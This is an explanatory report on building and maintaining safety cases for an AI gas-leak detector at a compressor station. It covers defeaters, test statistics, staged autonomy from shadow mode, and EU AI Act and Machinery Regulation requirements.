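The right-hand column of the station's table lists defeaters, the Assurance 2.0 term for reasons why a claim may be false or the evidence may not support it. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the framework, want engineers to look for defeaters actively and record them in the case, along with the answer to each. If the AI misses three of ten test releases, the result contradicts the claim about the model. If it detects all ten but every test took place in dry weather, the claim may still be true, but the tests provide little evidence that it holds in rain.

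Chen and colleagues explain that engineers must either answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk. Assurance 2.0 also requires them to justify the steps in their reasoning with "side claims". At the station, engineers might argue that the AI will detect real leaks because it detected nitrogen from a nozzle. The side claim would be that real leaks and the nitrogen sound alike to the microphones, and the engineers would have to test it.

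In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that several published defeaters, or doubts about a safety case, were too vague to be useful, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a standard card that records what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team has dealt with it. One example card is for a drone that combines radar, camera and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. Its safety case assumed that using several sensors would make detection more reliable, but when the sensors were out of calibration, combining them amplified the errors they shared. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The card remains open because the proposed fix, which keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, is not available on every model of drone.

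A card for the station might read "unless a leak behind the north wall reaches neither the gas detector nor the microphones". It would list the test releases behind that wall, the extra detector the company installed, the remaining risk and the changes that should prompt a reassessment. Gohar and colleagues demonstrate the cards on two systems but have not yet studied how well other teams use them.

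Reusable argument patterns can save work on common problems. Lee and colleagues offer one for AI systems whose correct output is hard to establish, in which engineers argue that the AI adds no risk compared with an existing system. The company could use it to argue that the AI finds at least as many leaks as fixed detectors do. But the fixed systems in the offshore study missed almost half of all releases, so the AI could match them and still not be good enough. Paterson and colleagues also warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. For example, a safety case for a station in a closed building would not suit an open-air station, where wind carries gas away from the detectors.

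### Keeping the case valid after a change

A safety case describes a particular plant and model, and both will change. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends recording in advance how the system can change during the period the claim covers. For the station, the company could link likely events to the claims they affect:

| Event | What to reassess first |
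|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the model | Data and model, with a retest of every failure found in earlier versions |
| Staff move a compressor or build a wall | Operating conditions, data and shared misses |
| The company tests the gas detector less often | Architecture and the AI's target |
| The station loses its night shift | Human role |
| The AI fails its monthly test, or the station trips for no known reason | Model, then the hazard analysis |

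The third event is easy to overlook because nobody modifies the AI. Suppose less frequent testing doubles the detector's misses to 2%, and a tenth of them still have a shared cause. The AI's permitted miss rate then falls from 44% to about 17%. If the AI has also drifted and now misses 40% of leaks, the station no longer meets its target, although it would have met the target after either change alone.

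Using a system can also reveal hazards that the original analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues report that an AI for diagnosing prostate cancer sometimes classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the diseased tissue. The team had not identified this hazard during design and had to return to the first stage of AMLAS. Similarly, an AI at the station could correctly detect a leak but name the wrong compressor, sending the technician to the wrong place.

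*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company's draft framework for autonomous robots, proposes different responses to a change in the system and a change in its surroundings. If the robot's behaviour gets worse, it loses some of its authority. If the surroundings gradually move away from the tested conditions, the company recertifies the robot for the new ones or revises the permitted conditions. This distinction helps engineers find the right remedy, but letting the leak detector keep its full role in the meantime would be risky. Once the background noise is outside the tested range, nobody knows how many leaks the AI misses, so the company should stop relying on it until new tests are complete.

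Eide and Holt also want every confirmed failure to become a compulsory scenario in the next certification test. This would stop a company from retraining the model and then getting it certified on easier examples. For small changes, they mention the US Food and Drug Administration's practice of approving a range of modifications in advance. The station could get similar advance approval for replacing a microphone with one of the same type, which would then need only a short test instead of a full reassessment.

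The plant manager should sign the safety case, because that person can order the AI out of service and bears the consequences of the decision. The AI's supplier can sign for the test results but cannot accept the risk for the plant. Operators and maintenance staff should help write the case, and an independent assessor should state in writing whether they agree with it. The signature should cover one version of the model, the listed operating conditions and a fixed period. An engineer could approve minor changes within limits the manager has already accepted, but a retrained model should go back to the manager and the assessor.

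### What can go wrong with safety cases?

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's findings as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

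Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, reported that the Nimrod's manufacturers wrote its safety case without involving the crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base, where very few people knew the case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled. Haddon-Cave called such cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their writers set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be.

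Two years without a missed leak is weak evidence that an AI can detect leaks. If leaks occur once every ten years on average, even an AI that could detect nothing would have such a record about 82% of the time.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has been a prominent critic of safety cases. In 2011 testimony to a US Senate committee, posted online by the MIT Energy Initiative as *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, she describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which staff write elaborate safety arguments but do little to make the plant safe. Sujan et al. (2016) note that studies, including one by Leveson, have found little evidence that safety cases help regulators to oversee companies. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that the approach makes companies take much more responsibility for managing their own risks. That benefit is plausible, but it isn't evidence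 that safety cases help regulators.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety researchers at York, reject some of the criticism, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. This concession is significant because two of the three helped to create AMLAS.

Another criticism is that nobody can say how confident a reader should be in the finished case. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the station's seven claims. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all seven claims are true is about 70%. Depending on how the doubts are related, it could be from 65% to 95%. The original 95% is also a personal judgement, so the calculation can make a guess look like a measurement. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby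 argue that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. They separately assess the support for a case, the attempts to defeat it and the doubts that remain.

One proposed remedy for confirmation bias is to have people build a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave, who still considers safety cases invaluable, recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving a major role to the people who operate and maintain the equipment. Both proposals make it harder to write a case that merely confirms a decision, but they don't remove the incentive to do so. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team lists doubts it can easily answer and leaves out the serious ones.

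An independent assessor can make this harder by listing their own doubts before reading the team's. The assessor also needs access to the original recordings, enough time to run new tests and the power to withhold approval. Before testing begins, the company should write down which results would lead it to refuse the AI authority to trip the station. If the team can't think of any, the company has probably already decided to grant that authority.

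## How much evidence is enough before the AI may act alone?

The safety case for the compressor station claims that the AI catches a certain share of leaks, and this claim needs evidence. The station will never have a long record of real leaks to test it against, as a short calculation shows.

### Counting leaks without a miss

Suppose the AI misses each leak with probability p, independently of the others. It then catches n leaks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 10%, the AI would catch 29 in a row only 4.7% of the time. After 29 leaks and no misses, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, because a worse AI would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record. In general,

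n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. At 95% confidence the answer is close to 3/p, a shortcut called the rule of three. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, apply the formula to laser scanners that detect cars, and get 299 tests for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%.

The right limit for the station depends on what the company relies on the AI to do:

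| Task of the AI | Miss rate to rule out | Leaks to catch without a miss | Waiting time at one station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch at least half of the leaks the gas detector misses | 50% | 5 | 5,000 years |
| Trip the station without a gas detector, at SIL 1 | 10% | 29 | 290 years |
| Confirm the gas detector's alarms before a trip | 1% | 299 | 3,000 years |
| Trip the station without a gas detector, at SIL 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 30,000 years |

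The first row matches the station's safety case, where the gas detector misses 1% of leaks and the AI and the detector together may miss 0.5%. Five tests are enough for this row, but the gas detector misses a leak only once in 1,000 years. The SIL rows leave out the valve, whose failures also count toward any SIL limit. Twenty stations with the same AI would still need more than 14 years to collect 29 real leaks, and the company would have to leave the model unchanged throughout.

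The 29-leak test also often fails good systems. An AI that misses 5% of leaks is well within a 10% limit, but it would pass only 23% of the time because it must catch all 29. A fairer test uses 180 leaks and allows up to 11 misses. An AI that misses 10% of leaks would pass this test less than 5% of the time, while one that misses 5% would pass about 81% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends planning tests this way, by setting in advance both the chance of accepting a bad system and the chance of rejecting a good one.

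Measuring a miss rate precisely takes far more data than showing that it is below a limit. For the runway-sign detector, Pai wanted the measured rate to be within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, with a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. That takes 26,393 independent images. This figure overestimates the number needed because the formula works for any distribution of errors.

The 95% confidence level is a convention. At 99%, the 29 leaks become 44 and the 299 become 459. Not every standard sets a level. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that ISO 21448, a safety standard for assisted and automated driving, doesn't. The company should choose a level before testing starts, when nobody knows which choice would let the AI pass.

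The company should also decide in advance what happens after a miss. If the AI misses one leak, the company needs 46 tests instead of 29 to support the same claim. If it instead repairs the fault and restarts the count after every miss, it will eventually get 29 detections in a row, even if the repairs achieve nothing. An AI that still misses 10% of leaks would reach 29 after about 200 releases on average. Littlewood and Wright argued in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the repair made no difference (cited in Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

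Wrong trips are much easier to study because the station produces evidence about them every minute. If they occur at random an average of r times a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−rT). At one a year, the chance of none in three years is only 5%, so three years without a wrong trip support the claim that the rate is below one a year.

The safety case allows six wrong trips per station per year. If all twenty stations run the AI for a year and record no more than 101 false alarms in total, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the average is below six. An AI with a true average of 5.3 is within the limit but would meet that condition only about a third of the time, while one that averages three would almost always meet it. The company therefore needs a better detector than the limit suggests, or several more years of records. The twenty station-years also contain less evidence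 than they seem to, because one snowstorm can cause false alarms at many stations on the same day.

### What can replace real leaks?

Staged releases are the closest substitute for real leaks. At ten a month, the station could complete the 180-release test in 18 months. But technicians tend to release gas from a clean nozzle, during working hours and in tolerable weather, while real leaks come from cracked welds and worn seals at any hour. Engineers could choose the time and place of each release at random and send the gas through damaged parts removed from service.

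The first claim in the table is hard to test for a different reason. If the AI caught at least 15 of 20 test releases that the gas detector missed, that would be good evidence that it catches more than half of such leaks. But if the detector misses only 1% of leaks, engineers would need about 2,000 random releases to find those 20. In practice they would release gas where they expect the detector to fail, such as downwind of it, and the result would hold only for leaks like those.

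Simulation can produce thousands of leaks in every combination of wind, size and position, including ones too dangerous to stage. It is good at revealing weaknesses, such as an AI that fails whenever the wind comes from the north, but poor at proving a low miss rate, because the simulator may leave out conditions that confuse the AI. For example, engineers can't tell from ten thousand successes in a simulator without fog whether the AI will detect leaks in fog. They can check for this problem by running some releases both in simulation and physically. If the AI catches 98% of the simulated leaks but only 85% of the same leaks when staged, the simulated figure is too optimistic.

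In fault-injection tests, engineers deliberately mute a microphone, freeze a camera image or cut the computer's power. Each test has a clear pass mark, for example that the operator gets an "AI out of service" message within a minute and the gas detectors keep working. These tests can show that the station copes with a broken AI, but not whether a working AI recognises leaks.

Recordings of past incidents are valuable because they contain real leaks, but an archive holds only the leaks that somebody noticed. Those were probably the louder and more visible ones, so testing the AI on them will tend to make it look better than it is. The recordings may also come from different microphones from the ones the AI uses. Once developers have used a recording to adjust the model, that recording is no longer an independent test.

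Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of sampling. For a small network, software can prove that no input within a stated range produces a forbidden output. If the network received only six gas readings, engineers might prove that it trips whenever any reading exceeds a given limit, whatever the others are, which no number of tests could establish. An image has far too many possible values for such a complete proof, and nobody can write "shows a leak" as a formula over pixels. Proofs for images usually cover only small changes, such as brightening a picture by up to 2%. They show only that the AI's answer stays the same, so if it misses the leak in the original picture, it will also miss it in the brighter ones.

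### Borrowing evidence from other sites

Twenty stations gather evidence twenty times as fast as one, if their records are comparable. Functional safety standards let a company rely on a product's history under a concept called "proven in use". As Flehmig and colleagues describe it, the company must document the conditions of past use, show a low enough rate of dangerous failures through a working reporting system, and analyse every difference between the old use and the new one. They consider it an open question whether the concept can be applied directly to AI.

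Self-driving cars show how uncertain predictions for a new site can be. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses records from seven cities to predict crash rates in cities where the cars have not yet driven. For Denver, the model predicts about one crash per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.9. For Miami, the interval runs from 0.045 to 11.3, a 250-fold range. A company that opens a twenty-first station in an unusual place, such as a windy coast, could be similarly uncertain about how well its leak detector will work there.

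Bayesian methods quantify how much earlier evidence should count. Before the tests, engineers state how likely they think each possible miss rate is, then update those probabilities with the results. Suppose the AI is either good and misses 5% of leaks, or bad and misses 40%, and engineers think it is 80% likely to be good. If it then catches all five leaks staged in a test, the probability that it is good rises to about 98%. With the same results, engineers who started at 50% would end at about 91%.

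The starting belief matters even more for stricter claims. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many failure-free demands an assessor needs to see before being 99% sure that the next 46 will also succeed. Under the common starting assumption that every failure probability is equally likely, the answer is 4,602. They then kept only a rough outline of that assumption and used the least favourable belief that fitted it, a method called conservative Bayesian inference, and the answer rose to 46,861. This method spares engineers from defending a detailed belief they don't really hold, but in this case it makes the test ten times as long.

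*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) treats a new software version the same way as a new city. A pipeline company could therefore count a small part of the old model's record towards a retrained one, but only if it has good reason to think the new model is no worse.

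### When the tests differ from real leaks

These calculations assume that the test leaks are a fair sample of the leaks the station will have. Suppose the AI misses 2% of leaks in dry weather and 20% in snow. If technicians carry out 90% of the test releases in dry weather and the rest in snow, they will measure a miss rate of about 3.8%. But if 40% of real leaks happen in snow, because seals shrink in the cold, the AI will miss 9.2% of them. More releases in the same mix of weather would only make the company more certain of the wrong figure.

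Engineers can correct for a known difference by weighting each group of tests by how often its conditions occur. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that existing test cases often don't follow real operating frequencies. But the station has so few leaks that the 40% would be a guess. Requiring a separate minimum result for each important condition, including snow, is safer. This only works if the company has listed the conditions in which the AI may operate. Khlaaf argues that without such limits nobody can really evaluate an AI system's risk.

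Patel and Jung tested how well a car detector's results in clear weather carry over to rain. The detector rejects its own uncertain detections, and they chose the cut-off in clear weather so that on average no more than 10% of the accepted detections in a frame would be wrong. With that cut-off, the share was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. A standard score for how well the system separates right from wrong detections rose slightly in rain, from 0.844 to 0.856, so an engineer who watched only that score would have missed the increase in errors. The rainy and clear recordings came from different places and traffic, so rain may not explain the whole increase.

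Engineers can easily overcount their evidence. Successive frames of one recording show the same cars from almost the same position. When Patel and Jung counted each frame as a separate test, 168 of their 240 comparisons gave a clear answer. When they counted each recording once, which they think is correct, only five did. At the compressor station, a ten-minute staged leak gives ten readings of a single leak. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case even slight correlation between failures can make a claim dangerously optimistic.

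Engineers can provide some protection while the AI is running by having the system flag unfamiliar recordings. They can describe each recording by a few measurements, such as its loudness in different frequency bands, and calculate its distance from the nearest training examples. The system flags any recording beyond a set distance. To test this, engineers can leave all recordings made in snow out of the training data and check whether the system flags them.

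The distance is hard to set. If the check flags one ordinary reading in 1,000, the operator gets about 526 warnings a year. If engineers relax the check, some unfamiliar inputs pass as normal. Patel and Jung found a similar trade-off. In cases where a cut-off carried over from another condition kept wrong detections below 1%, it also discarded at least 71% of the correct ones. A real leak is also unusual, so it may well trigger the check. The system should therefore never discard a leak alarm because the input is unfamiliar. Somebody should look at any unfamiliar input, because the system's "no leak" answer is no longer trustworthy.

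### What have recent studies measured?

The hydrogen study by Flehmig and colleagues, from October 2026, is one of the most thorough recent industrial examples. It used 26 releases, 22 of them physical experiments and the rest simulated. The researchers put all the readings from each experiment or simulation in either the training or the test data, so they never tested the model on a run it had learned from. The final test covered 14,694 sensor readings, but these came from only four releases, so they are far from 14,694 independent tests.

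The forecast's average error is 1.8 percentage points when the model is given the true leak rate. In a real leak, the model would have to use its own estimate of the rate, which raises the error to 2.5 points. Its 95% uncertainty ranges were cautious and contained 99% of the measured concentrations. But they were 12.8 points wide on average, and the conventional shutdown trips at a gas concentration of 4%. An operator could learn from these ranges that gas is building up, but often not whether it will pass the trip point.

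Another version of the model had an average error of 2.1 points, almost as good, but its uncertainty ranges were too narrow and often missed the true value in larger leaks. Average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an operator can trust the stated uncertainty.

These results do not establish a safety integrity level (SIL). The researchers call the work a proof of concept, and they did not count how often the forecast would have missed a dangerous concentration or raised a false alarm. Even if it had been right about all four test releases, the results would support only a miss rate below 53%. If all 26 releases had been independent tests and the AI had passed every one, that upper limit would be about 11%, still just outside SIL 1.

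Flehmig and colleagues also describe an earlier model that comes closer to a trip decision, predicting whether the hydrogen concentration at a given place will exceed the flammable limit after 200 seconds. Its reported accuracy was promising, but it treated successive readings from the same release as separate samples, and they doubt it would work as well on new leaks.

Le and Stadler scored their agent for rebooting plant processes in penalty points, which can't be converted into a probability of failure on demand. The Observer-i has a SIL 3 certificate but no published rate of missed leaks. None of these sources contains evidence that a learned model recognises real emergencies reliably enough for even SIL 1. A model might still be that reliable, but showing it would take at least 29 independent, realistic tests without a miss. That is a modest number for an industry that has studied gas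 releases for decades.

### From shadow mode to acting alone

No single test settles the question, so the company can extend the AI's authority in stages and use each stage to collect the evidence for the next. The AI starts in shadow mode, where it receives live data and records its decisions but cannot act on them. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the gas detectors can always trip the station by themselves.

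| Stage | Required before it begins | Reasons to step back |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: the AI only records its decisions | The AI passes tests on recordings its developers never saw; technicians confirm that it has no connection to the valves | It is out of service more than 1% of the time, or takes over a minute to decide |
| Advice: the AI warns the operator | 18 months in shadow mode; at most 11 misses in 180 staged releases, with a separate minimum for snow | It misses three of the ten monthly releases, or the background noise leaves the tested range |
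| Action with a veto: the station trips after five minutes unless the operator cancels | At most 101 false alarms in a year across twenty stations, counted before operators reject any; operators handle 27 of 30 drills correctly, including drills with AI errors | An operator cancels a correct trip, or several countdowns end without an answer |
| Action alone: the station trips at once | At most five misses in 20 releases that the gas detector misses; ten full trips on command, with every valve closing in time; an explanation for every earlier false alarm | The AI misses a real leak, trips without a known cause, or causes three wrong trips in a month |

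At the expected rate of 5.3 wrong trips a year, each station would have three in one month by chance only about once in eight years, so three in a month is a good reason to suspect that something has changed. A failed monthly test and any change to the model also apply at every later stage.

Shadow mode is best at measuring false alarms. If the AI would have tripped the station at 3:00 and the station runs normally until morning, the alarm was probably false. False alarms are harder to identify once the AI actually trips the station, because the falling pressure can silence a leak before anyone finds it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same problem in cars, where a safe outcome after the car brakes doesn't show that it needed to brake. Engineers then have to use the data recorded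 beforehand to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and the answer depends on their model.

Operators shouldn't see the AI's decisions in shadow mode, because those decisions could influence their own and bias the comparison. Somebody else has to check each recorded alarm promptly and report any real leak, even if this disrupts the experiment.

Shadow mode can't show whether the valves close in the right order, how a trip affects the neighbouring stations or how well staff handle the restart. The last stage therefore requires ten real trips on command.

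### Why success as an adviser is incomplete evidence

In the running example, a year of advice with no wrong shutdown is largely due to the operator, so it doesn't show that the AI can act without approval. The operator rejects so many false alarms that the chance of such a year is 59%. If the same AI acted alone, the chance would be about 0.5%.

The operator's actions may have hidden other AI errors too. If a technician smelled gas and closed a valve before the AI raised an alarm, the log may record a successful shutdown and no AI failure. If the operator accepted a warning and shut the station down, staff may have counted the warning as correct without finding a leak. Operators may also have switched the AI off during noisy maintenance, when it would have been most likely to make errors.

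The company should record what the AI decided before anyone responded to it, together with the model version and the sensor data. Someone other than the operator on duty should later decide whether there was a leak. The company should count missed leaks and false alarms separately, because six errors in a year could mean six unnecessary shutdowns or six undetected leaks. Salako and Muhammad found that even assessors who try to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from records that mix the two kinds of error.

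A false trip that the operator vetoes costs the company almost nothing, but the company still has to count it as a wrong trip when it considers removing the operator.

### Limiting the risk while the evidence grows

Aircraft makers face a similar shortage of evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that a new type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the whole fleet may eventually make 100 million or more. The tests can't support a safety claim about all those flights, but they can support one about the first six months with a few aircraft. Six months of safe flying then support a claim about the next six with a larger fleet. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider this kind of "confidence bootstrapping" inevitable for self-driving cars and offer a method for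 limiting the risk during the process.

The pipeline company can copy the first part of this approach by letting the AI act at one station for six months before extending its authority to the others. If the AI trips too often, only that station is affected. The second part works less well because, while every flight tests an aircraft's software, a station has only about a 5% chance of a real leak in six months. After six months without a leak, the company will know a good deal about wrong trips but almost nothing about missed leaks. It has to keep getting evidence about missed leaks from staged releases, however long the AI has been in service.

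Taking authority away should be much easier than granting it. A shift supervisor should be able to return the AI to an advisory role at once, without proving that it is faulty. To regain its authority, the AI should have to meet the entry criteria again, with its earlier misses still counted. If engineers retrained the model on the releases it had missed, they also need evidence from new releases, because the old ones now show only that it has learned those examples.

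## What do law and official guidance require?

The main new law in the European Union is the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These are legal to sell and use, but the provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to manage its risks, document it, make sure it keeps logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, here the pipeline company, has fewer duties.

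An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that must pass a check by an outside body before sale. Or it may have a use listed in the Act, such as a safety component in the supply of gas, electricity, water or heating. For the leak detector, both routes depend on what counts as a safety component.

### The two tests for a safety component

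A component qualifies as a safety component under the AI Act if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain how it interprets these two tests.

Under the first test, an AI performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. One of the examples is an AI that triggers a "safe stop" when dangerous conditions arise. Another, which closely resembles the compressor station's detector, is an AI in equipment for explosive atmospheres that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown.

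The second test depends on the consequences of failure, so it can cover an AI system that nobody designed for safety. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The software is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, even though saving energy is not a safety function.

False negatives, false positives, drift and late outputs all count as failures. Purely financial loss does not count as endangerment. A missed leak would therefore easily meet the second test, but a wrong trip that cost $300,000 and harmed nobody would not, though it might if it left the plant in a dangerous condition.

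The guidelines were still drafts in early December 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Even the final text will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines, so a company that departs from them should write down its reasons.

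### Why an AI that only warns may still be high-risk

For energy and water supply, the draft narrows the definition. The AI has to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly, which excludes systems that merely inform, support or optimise. The difficulty is deciding when a warning is mere information. Three of the European Commission's examples from electricity supply show the problem:

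| What the AI does | Who decides what to do | Draft classification |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdown procedures | A person | High-risk |
| Warns the control centre of a coming outage, as one of several precautions | A person | Not high-risk |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | A person | Not high-risk |

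A person decides in all three cases, so the legal distinction can't be between advising and acting. The first and third systems do nearly the same thing. The best explanation for treating them differently is probably that the first supports decisions about critical functions, but then it is odd that a warning of a coming outage isn't classified the same way.

The reasons given for excluding the outage warning are that the system is one precaution among several, it does not act by itself, and a false warning causes no outage. The last two would also apply to an AI that advises on shutdown procedures, which is high-risk, so the reasons don't help much in classifying other systems.

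They are also hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, where the European Commission writes that human involvement has no effect on whether a listed use is high-risk, so a provider can't remove the classification by adding an approval button. Human review may still help to show that the AI performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which can qualify for an exemption. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than preparatory work.

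An AI that advises on shutdowns falls within the listed uses, but one that adjusts compressor speeds all day without human approval may not if its purpose is to save fuel. The speed controller could still be high-risk as part of a regulated product if its failure would endanger people.

Backup equipment makes the leak detector harder to classify. The draft tells companies to consider whether another system could prevent the harm. It excludes an AI that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, partly because the existing safety systems work independently of it. But an AI that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges is high-risk, even though the European Commission describes it as an additional safeguard, "comparable to an emergency button". A leak detector that closes valves looks more like the bridge system, even at a station with good gas detectors. A leak detector that only warns could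 be classified either way.

If the pipeline company plans to move the AI from giving advice to taking action, it would be wise to prepare for high-risk status from the start, because the Act would require most of the evidence the company needs for the later stages anyway.

### Which plants are covered?

In the draft, the listed high-risk uses cover only operators that an EU country has identified as "critical entities" under a separate directive on the resilience of essential services. A large gas transmission company may well have that status, while a small operator with identical compressors may not, so the same leak detector can be high-risk at one station and not at another. The supplier doesn't need to know the operator's status, because the operator can demand compliance in the purchase contract without revealing it.

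This condition suits a law about keeping essential services running, but it is a poor guide to physical danger. The gas category covers production, storage, transmission and treatment of natural gas, but leaves out oil pipelines and oil refineries. Chemical works have no category of their own. An AI that shuts down a refinery or a reactor is therefore high-risk mainly if it is part of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment or machinery. The product must also be of a kind that needs an outside check. According to the European Commission, a manufacturer can't escape this classification by checking its own product, even if it is allowed to do so because it followed official standards.

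The company can also take on the provider's legal duties by accident. Suppose it buys a leak detector sold for advice only, and its engineers connect the output to the shutdown valves. If the new purpose makes the system high-risk, those duties fall on the company, and they include technical documents it may not have and can't easily get. Suppliers may be tempted to forbid shutdown use in the small print while showing it in the brochure, but the European Commission does not accept such a disclaimer if the rest of the sales material promotes the high-risk use.

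Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission is watching proposals to extend the infrastructure category to systems integral to reliability and continuity. That would bring in more AI systems whose main danger is a wrong shutdown. The present definition gives such shutdowns little weight unless they injure someone or cause damage.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It does not require a person to approve each decision. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to implement.

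Where appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to do five things:

| Ability under Article 14 | What it could mean at the compressor station |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The operator knows that the AI misses more leaks in snow, and sees when a camera has frozen |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training includes alarms that are wrong and leaks without an alarm |
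| Interpret the output correctly | The screen explains that a score of 99% does not mean a 99% chance of a leak |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The operator can cancel a countdown, or restart the station after checks |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | The operator can disconnect the AI while the gas detectors keep working |

The last ability needs care because stopping the AI and stopping the plant are different actions. A button labelled "Stop" could leave an operator unsure whether it closes the valves or prevents the AI from closing them.

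An immediate trip can probably comply with Article 14 even though nobody can override it in time. In the fast leak, the operator has two seconds, which is too short to use a veto, but can still reverse the result later and take the AI out of service. A provider that relied on this reading would need to show that the delay in human intervention was unavoidable and that oversight before and after the trip was good enough.

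Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company would struggle to meet that duty if it gave one operator a veto over twenty stations and no time to use it, or punished operators for stopping the gas. The Act does not set a minimum standard for performance, such as the share of mistaken shutdowns an operator has to catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, given how often people in experiments followed wrong advice.

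Providers also have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness under Article 15, which mentions backups and fail-safe plans as possible means. The Act doesn't set a permitted miss rate, so a company has to derive one from its own hazard analysis.

### When do the duties begin?

In 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for listed uses, such as gas supply. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

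One reason for the delay was that the supporting standards were not ready. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

McCann FitzGerald explains that a listed system in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline in 2030 for systems that public authorities use. A private pipeline company could install the leak detector in November 2027 and avoid duties that would apply to an identical one installed in January 2028. It might then hesitate to retrain a model that had drifted, for fear of losing the exemption. Routine retraining may not count as a significant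 design change, but giving the AI control of the valves is much more likely to.

### The separate route for machinery

The 2026 amendment leaves the detailed requirements for AI in machines to machinery law, so that manufacturers do not have to meet two overlapping sets of rules. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, well before the high-risk chapter of the AI Act.

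The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" before they go on sale. The manufacturer cannot do the assessment alone, even if it follows a standard. For a machine with such a system built in, the same requirement applies to that system.

The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover how the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve after sale. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings of a safety function, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. The system has to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, which would let an investigator see what the AI decided before a missed shutdown. People must be able to correct the machine at all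 times to keep it safe. These requirements are binding and more concrete than most of the AI Act.

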